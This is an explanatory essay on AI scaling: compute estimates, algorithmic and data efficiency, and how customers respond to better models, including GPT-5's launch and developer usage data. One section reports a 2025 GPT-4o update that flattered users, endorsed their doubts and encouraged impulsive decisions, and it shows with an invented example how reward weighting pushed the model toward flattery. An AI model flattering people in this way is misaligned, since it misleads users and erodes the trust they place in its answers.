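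Nesov's earlier estimate shows how outsiders came to guess too high. Working partly from what Anthropic charges and what it probably costs to run a model, Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After McCandlish's disclosure, Nesov lowered the estimate to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To make the smaller model fit the same prices, Nesov also had to assume that Anthropic's chips spend more of their time idle, so a model's price is weak evidence about its training compute.

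The largest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, as charted by Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, or about nine times McCandlish's threshold. The seven models with the largest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so the ranking may be missing some of the largest training runs.

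Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering part of the index, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5.1 may be one of the exceptions that McCandlish's "most" allows for. But if the Fable models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure Nesov uses as an example, Anthropic would have nearly matched GPT-6 Astra with a third of the compute.

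### Why a smaller run can win

According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better training methods are now the main source of growth in ability, so a model's loss is much more informative than the compute used in its training run. He also thinks a developer working at full speed could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any run.

A better model from a smaller training run need not contradict the scaling law, because each law describes one recipe, meaning a particular body of text, model design, optimiser and set of training choices. A better recipe has a lower curve. Algorithmic efficiency measures the distance between two recipes' curves by comparing the compute each needs to reach the same performance.

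The next table is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses the formula from the start, with a floor of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.1, and assumes the new recipe is ten times as efficient as the old one at every size.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with the old recipe | Loss with the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| 10^25 | 1.79 | 1.63 |
| 10^26 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| 10^27 | 1.50 | 1.40 |

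A company with the new recipe reaches a loss of 1.50 with 10^26 FLOP, while a rival with the old one needs 10^27. Both results match the predictions of their own recipes' scaling curves. If a company trains a model with the old recipe at 10^26 FLOP, and a year later trains another with the new recipe at half that, the loss falls from 1.63 to about 1.54. With either recipe, more compute lowers the loss, but an outsider who plotted only these two models might conclude the opposite.

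The new recipe is also no reason to stop scaling, because ten times the compute still lowers its loss from 1.50 to 1.40.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the startup Magic, gives a real example. It describes four runs with a single recipe, each about ten times larger than the last, and compares them with open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic measures loss in bits per byte of text, which removes the effect of different token vocabularies.

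| Model | Private code | Recent research papers | Worked mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, about 10^21 FLOP | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| Magic, about 10^22 FLOP | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| Magic, about 10^23 FLOP | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, about 10^24 FLOP | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Magic's efficiency relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 times | 45 times | 127 times |

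Magic matched DeepSeek's base model with about $0.5 million of computing, roughly half the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The gain came from tens of changes to the model design, optimiser, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied.

The last row also shows that a recipe's measured efficiency depends on what it is tested on. Magic's advantage over the same DeepSeek model ranges from 21 times on mathematics papers to 127 times on worked solutions. Part of this advantage may come from DeepSeek training past the compute-optimal point to save on running costs, as Meta did with its smaller Llama 3 models.

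Outsiders usually have to infer efficiency. Epoch AI uses benchmark trends and data on each model's training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. If the compute figures are too high, the method attributes to compute some gains that came from software. Nesov's two guesses for the training compute of the Opus 4 models differ by a factor of four, and using the lower one would attribute that whole factor to software instead of compute. *My picture of the present in AI* had already included a guess that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of all progress in AI. McCandlish's disclosure is a reason to lean towards the upper end.

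Even when a jump in capability is large and well documented, it can be hard to tell how much each cause contributed. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to research by its human staff, but kept the details secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says a larger training run probably also contributed.

### Better text or better models

A developer with a limited budget would like to know whether better training text or better model design improves a model more. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster, and Jerry Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a recent recipe on old text, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

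The training recipes ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, spanning six years of changes to optimisers, normalisation, starting values and much else. The training text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out the pages that improve a model. Patel and Han ranked the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because they could not compare losses between models trained on different text. They repeated runs to reduce the noise.

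At 10^19 FLOP, better text made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains also multiply when measured in compute, the 2025 models trained on the 2025 text were about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 models trained on the 2019 text. That is a gain of about 1.9 times a year, or roughly 1.5 from text multiplied by 1.24 from models.

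These numbers don't apply directly to a run like Anthropic's, which may be ten million times larger. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText can supply that in a single pass, so the experiment could measure the benefit of later collections' better quality but hardly any benefit of their larger size. At 10^26 FLOP the same rule calls for about 18 trillion tokens, or 2,000 passes through OpenWebText. A frontier developer that still had only the 2019 text would therefore lose much more than a factor of 12 in efficiency.

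Patel and Han point out an effect in the other direction. A small model has little capacity, so each poor page displaces something useful, whereas a very large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn what matters. Strict filtering also shrinks the collection, so a large run has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training once on a larger, less carefully chosen one. Careful selection therefore probably matters less at the frontier than in this experiment.

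The figure for models is also likely to be too low. Much research on model design aims to make large runs possible. As a run grows, the adjustments to the parameters can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. These problems are rare in a run of 10^19 FLOP, so the experiment doesn't count the benefit of fixing them. Magic had to build a stable set-up before it could look for efficiency, because its first attempts at larger runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways".

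Another limitation is that the tests are easy, because small models can't do hard ones. Gains on simple multiple-choice questions may not match gains in writing software, which is what Anthropic's customers mostly buy.

### What this means for spending on data

Suppose that better text makes each operation 1.5 times as effective, the yearly rate in Patel and Han's experiment. For a developer planning a $300 million run, that is worth about another $150 million of compute. The developer can also reuse the text in every later run and in most of its experiments. Spending tens of millions of dollars on finding, buying and cleaning text would be an excellent investment, even if the gain in a full-size run were considerably smaller.

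The difficulty is that a developer can forecast the return on compute from a fitted curve and has nothing comparable for data.

Gains from data could also run out. Like Sutskever in 2024, Patel and Han point to the limited stock of text, and they add that a developer can only filter a fixed collection so far. If filtering stops helping and synthetic text can't make up for it, the main source of progress in pre-training would stall. They did not test synthetic text and have no specific reason to expect a stall, but they consider whether one will happen a crucial question.

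However, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has observed that automated researchers could improve training text by trial and error. They would train many small models on different mixtures and keep what works. This would shift spending from people who curate text to chips that test it, so a developer with a larger data budget might also need a larger compute budget.

### Improvements that only show at scale

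Testing on small models works only if a change that helps them also helps large ones. Many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit changes with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

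A researcher who tested that design at the small size could easily reject it. With an exponent of 0.1, an efficiency gain of 1.1 times lowers the reducible loss by less than 1%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between two runs. A gain of four times lowers it by 13%, which is easy to detect.

Some algorithmic improvements matter more at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws mostly on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, notes that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew as models got larger. It also suggests that the 2020 rule for model size wasn't corrected until Chinchilla in 2022 partly because the error mattered little until training runs became huge. The exponents in the two rules support this. Starting from the same small model, the 2020 rule makes a model 1.7 times too large after a tenfold increase in compute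 and almost five times too large after a thousandfold one.

Small runs can also make a change look more useful than it is in large models. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones, and that it could remove some features common to most language models without hurting performance at scale. Strict text filtering may be another example, if Patel and Han are right about large models. A developer that relies on small runs will therefore adopt some changes that don't help large models and reject some that would.

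Scale dependence also complicates Kaplan's claim that a developer could stay at the frontier with runs of fixed size. In Davidson's example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. By the 2025 curve, the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the company reports that its methods have become about 3.3 times as efficient. But it has tested the new methods only in the larger run. With the original 10^25 FLOP, they might match what the old methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. The company would get the rest of the reported gain only if its runs kept growing.

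Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI and others have argued that scale-dependent gains make this less likely, because estimates of past progress include the benefit of growing compute. Davidson agrees in principle but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months and compute does not grow much in that time. If that is right, most of the gains that Kaplan describes would remain at a constant run size. Only the companies have the data to check this, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

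### Why the compute bill still grows

You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Magic paid about $4 million for roughly 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At that price, a training run at McCandlish's limit of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $250 million, or about 2.5% of Anthropic's spending that quarter. Anthropic uses different chips and may pay more or less.

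Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Experiments take a lot of compute when an improvement's effect depends on scale, because the reliable way to find out whether a change works in a large run is to test it in a fairly large one. Testing 50 ideas at a tenth of the size of a 10^26 FLOP run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times as much as the run itself. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, based on a conversation with an Anthropic researcher, describes successful experiments going to the people who decide on the big runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute.

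AI assistance adds to this demand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. It argues that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute, and that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. Spending on chips therefore rises as research labor gets cheaper. In one project, teams of Claude agents worked for 800 hours on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models, so a developer would need larger, more expensive tests to make use of it.

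Writing a token of synthetic data takes about a third as much compute as training on one. With Nesov's guess of 450 billion active parameters, writing 10 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer writes ten versions of everything and keeps the best, the total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That might be more compute than the training run that uses the data, since Nesov now guesses that training such a model takes 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

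SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes the AI labs as "laser focused" on increasing compute for reinforcement learning. McCandlish's figure already includes reinforcement learning, so for most Claude models, pre-training and the final round of reinforcement learning together used less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's other spending on reinforcement learning would go to testing reward schemes and training environments, and to unreleased models.

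Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. That cost depends on how many people use Claude and how long the model reasons for each answer, and a cheaper training run does not reduce it.

Anthropic has not settled on small runs. According to a comment that Willison (2025) posted, the company told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and used less than 10^26 FLOP, but that future models would be much bigger. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times McCandlish's threshold of 10^26. A run that large would fit Amodei's early 2025 argument that companies spend their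 savings from efficiency on better models.

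## GPT-5's launch and how customers respond to better models

Amodei expects companies to spend their efficiency savings on better models. A company that does this recovers the money only if customers pay for the improvement. This is the last of the three links in the case for scaling, and scaling laws don't predict whether customers will pay. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with record scores, then fixed problems with the product over the following week.

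### A strong model and a bad week

In April 2025 Altman delayed GPT-5 again and released o3 and o4-mini in the meantime, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. The name GPT-5 suggested another hundredfold increase in compute. The model probably used less than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) still called it "a significant leap in intelligence".

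GPT-5 fixed 74.9% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.5 six months earlier, and scored 88% on Aider's programming test, compared with GPT-4.5's 45%. With reasoning switched on, it did better than o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer output tokens, and its answers to typical ChatGPT questions were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. Developers paid $1.25 per million input tokens, half of GPT-4o's price and a sixtieth of GPT-4.5's.

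In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was several models behind a router. The router sent most questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model, based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand and which answers they preferred. The design can save a lot of money, since long reasoning is expensive.

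GPT-5's router broke on launch day, and Altman said the next day that the outage had lasted part of the day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber." Misleading performance charts and tight message limits also annoyed users. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT for signed-in users, almost without warning. Some people had built their work around a particular model, and others missed GPT-4o's warm manner.

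OpenAI gave way within about a day, when Altman announced that paying subscribers could go back to GPT-4o and that their GPT-5 allowance would double. Within a week users could choose between automatic routing, the fast model and the reasoning model. Altman also promised to make GPT-5's personality warmer and to give plenty of notice before any future removal of GPT-4o.

A loss forecast could have predicted very little of what happened at GPT-5's launch. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models of that period had about the same loss as GPT-4o's, so an accurate forecast would have predicted a base model that was hardly better. That might have tempered hopes for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But the forecast would have missed the gains in coding and accuracy, which came mostly from later training, and it would not have accounted for the faulty router or people's attachment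 to an older model.

### An update that passed its tests

The cold tone that users disliked in GPT-5 was partly deliberate. OpenAI wanted the model to be "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and it cut the share of flattering replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to invite flattery. It acknowledged that such cuts can lower user satisfaction.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

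The April update changed only the model's post-training, the stage in which OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

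An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins whenever the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, and training then pushes the model towards flattery on similar questions. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described the related danger of training for too long against an imperfect reward.

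The update went through four kinds of check before release:

- Standard test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery.
- Staff who try out each new model by hand were uneasy. Some told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none of them named flattery as the problem.
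- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.

OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions than to its testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". It now treats problems with a model's personality, and similar problems, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics are good.

The A/B test result is uncomfortable for investors because the test comes closer to measuring customer demand than any benchmark does, and it favoured the version that OpenAI had to withdraw. Customers also wanted different things. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI pointed out that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week and that no single default personality could suit them all. A few months later, many users complained that GPT-5 was too cold.

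### Developer traffic and benchmark scores

Developers are easier to study than ChatGPT users because some of them buy models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hundreds of models and publishes how much each is used. In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported that models scoring 10 points higher on measured intelligence had about 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% more in late 2025. The estimate probably combines OpenRouter's traffic with the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, since the article lists both among its subjects. If the effect compounds, a 20-point lead would have meant 2.9 times the traffic in late 2025 and 1.4 times in 2026.

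EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) cautions that its estimate describes a correlation and counts traffic, not people. Such an estimate also helps show how developers divide their traffic among models. Total demand can grow quickly while the best model's advantage shrinks.

*Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), a cruder, automated analysis by The Stochastic Parrot, compared the scores and OpenRouter traffic of 26 popular models and found no link. Its central estimate, converted to a 10-point lead, is 14% less traffic, with a range from 50% less to 49% more. That range includes The Information's 20% but not its earlier 69%. The sample contained only models that were already among the 50 most used, and leaving out weak, little-used models makes any link between quality and use look smaller.

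A more serious flaw in counting tokens is that token use can grow much faster than spending. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that tokens passing through the service grew 25-fold between the year to November 2025 and the year to November 2026, while spending grew ninefold. Most of the growth came from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one job and reread their earlier work at each step. An agent's average request carried 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. Developers increasingly used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for this rereading. These models' share of tokens rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026.

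But closed models, like those OpenAI and Anthropic sell, still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Based on those shares, customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Token counts therefore greatly overstate how far customers have moved away from the leading models.

Selland (2026) found in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* that about 80% of OpenRouter's volume went to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to those costing $5 or more. The title refers to Clayton Christensen's idea that a market leader eventually offers more performance than ordinary customers can use, after which they stop paying for improvements. The data are consistent with this, though Selland thinks the question is harder to answer than it looks. The 3.3% could also be a lot of revenue. If, hypothetically, the cheap models averaged 25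 cents and the expensive ones $7, the expensive models would bring in more revenue.

Data from another platform, Vercel, which hosts web applications, point the other way. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that most of the AI traffic there went to models less than two months old, and that a model's half-life was six weeks. These customers want something that new models offer, whether better answers, lower prices or both. If use halves every six weeks, seven-eighths of a model's traffic arrives in its first 18 weeks, so the company that trained it has to earn back the training cost quickly or move its customers to its next model.

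Neither platform is representative. OpenRouter's customers probably include an unusual number of people who shop around, because a company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or a cloud provider.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Comparisons between models also reflect differences in who chooses each model and what work they give it. A US export control directive removed much of this problem in June 2026, when it cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it. The suspension lasted 19 days. Most users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

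*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It measured the share of their pull requests, or proposed code changes, that they or a project's owners accepted within seven days. The study compared how this share changed when Fable 5 went away and came back with how it changed over the same days for 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday.

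Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% range −1.4 to +4.3). Hua found a change of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) across five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next. Across six upgrades, developers who switched got 2.4% more changes accepted per week than developers who stayed on another model (−4.9% to +10.2%). None of these results differs clearly from zero, although each new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro where Anthropic published scores for both the old and new models.

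This is the best-designed study of the question, but the acceptance rate is a crude measure. It was already about 95% before the upgrades, which left little room to rise. In a sample of changes, the developers who made them also accepted 95% themselves, and nobody else had approved the change in 90% of cases. The rate therefore mostly reflects whether a developer was satisfied, regardless of whether that took ten minutes or three hours.

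Hua's data also can't rule out gains that a business would want, such as a 5% increase in finished work. For a programmer who costs an employer $200,000 a year, that increase is worth $10,000, far more than most subscriptions cost.

Hua thinks the main reason for the result is that developers mostly give AI systems work that the older model could already do. After the upgrades, they did not appear to assign harder tasks, judging by the length of their descriptions, the number of files involved and the share of new features. Consistent with this, Fable 5's own users named it in 82.3% of their pull requests during its first three days, but in only 26.9% during the two weeks after it came back.

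### Finishing a whole job

Comparing the same two models on harder work gives a very different result. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with one that a client bought from a professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports scores of 15.8% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. The best system scored 2.5% when the benchmark began, though some of the rise since then comes from better software around the models.

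Both findings can be true. Opus 4.8 was already good enough for customers writing routine code. For customers who wanted a finished architectural drawing, the chance of success nearly doubled but was still below one in six.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks from the first round, in October 2026, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background themselves and use tools, and Epoch AI held them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In November Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*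 (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for an employee.

Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, but they illustrate why value can lag behind scores. An employer can't replace a researcher with a system that meets 65% of the criteria, because somebody has to find and fix the missing 35%. The system's value may stay low as its score climbs from 40% to 80%, then rise steeply near the top. Jason Wei had made the same argument about arithmetic.

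Company accounts show a similar lag. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of organisations, eight in ten respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% of organisations reported that it had contributed to operating profit, a share that had not risen from the year before, although the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had kept rising. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* also cites the consultancy Accenture, which thinks companies adopt the tools faster than they reorganise work around them. The time employees save raises profit only when the company sells more or spends less as a result.

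The 37% is a coarse measure because the question is only whether AI had any effect, so a company whose gain tripled during the year would still count once. The figure is good evidence that better models have not quickly brought profits to companies that saw none from AI before, but weak evidence about companies that already did.

### Growth in revenue and users

Even so, customers have been paying much more every year. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its compute bill until mid-2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Its computing capacity grew 9.5-fold over the same two years, nearly the same rate as its revenue.

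If revenue is proportional to R^b, as in the discussion of Altman's essay, these figures suggest that b is about 1, which is what the investment case requires. But Friar's capacity figures include the chips that serve customers, so demand was driving compute as well as compute driving demand.

The revenue figures and Hua's null result are compatible if value comes in steps. Hua compared two models that could both write working code on their own, while much of the revenue probably came from customers who previously had no such model. OpenRouter dates the change to early 2026, when only a few companies had models that worked well as agents. Agents overtook people in token use during the week of 2 February, and Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled that quarter. An investor who divided this revenue by the rise in benchmark scores would calculate an excellent return per point, but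 the next ten points might not bring another new kind of use.

ChatGPT's growth has even less to do with loss. The service had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Altman announced more than 800 million in October 2025, two months after GPT-5's troubled launch, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Weekly users therefore grew 60% in about five months, while OpenAI's base models were hardly improving, and 50% in the next year, when the loss was falling at its fastest rate on record. A forecast based on the loss curve would have put the faster growth in the second period. Better base models may well have helped, though, because growth naturally slows as a service runs out of new people to reach.

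### Price, speed, reliability and distribution

Some of the strongest influences on sales, such as price, don't appear in training curves. *Model release exhaustion*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that the six models that process most of OpenRouter's tokens deliver about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. Whether a better model is worth its price depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the better model costs $2 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a cheap one costs 5 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. Over ten tasks, the better model costs $19.50 more and prevents one failure on average, so it is worth its price only if a failure costs more than $19.50 to fix. A mistake in a legal contract easily costs that much, but a missorted email rarely does. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Fable 5.2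 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

The leading companies now compete on price and speed as well as intelligence. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, which is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and writes up to 30% faster. Customers can pay double to make it 2.5 times faster still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls that a remarkably good deal, although he thinks the model is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also stresses better results with fewer output tokens. More efficient models cost less to serve, so part of the benefit of better training may reach customers as lower prices instead of higher scores.

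Reliability also matters, and it depends on more than training. The suspension of Fable 5 left customers without the strongest model on sale for 19 days. When it was available, safety refusals could still send a request to another model. Hua notes that one in five Fable 5 runs on the benchmark Terminal-Bench fell back to Opus 4.8, which helps explain why Fable 5 led by only 1.6 points there. A fault in Anthropic's coding tool also degraded results for several days in April 2026, just as customers were trying the new Opus 4.7.

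How many people use a better model depends on its distribution. OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for almost a year before GPT-5, but most ChatGPT users stayed with the default. A few days after the launch, Altman said the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers from 7% to 24%. OpenAI achieved this mainly by changing how ChatGPT handled questions. A competitor with an equally good model but without ChatGPT's user base could not have produced the same increase.

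Users also have to like working with the model, as OpenAI found again in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest loss of any model the company had released and was level with Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that feedback was still mostly negative, because the model solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. Altman called its intelligence extraordinary and admitted that OpenAI had "more work ahead" to make its models nice to work with.
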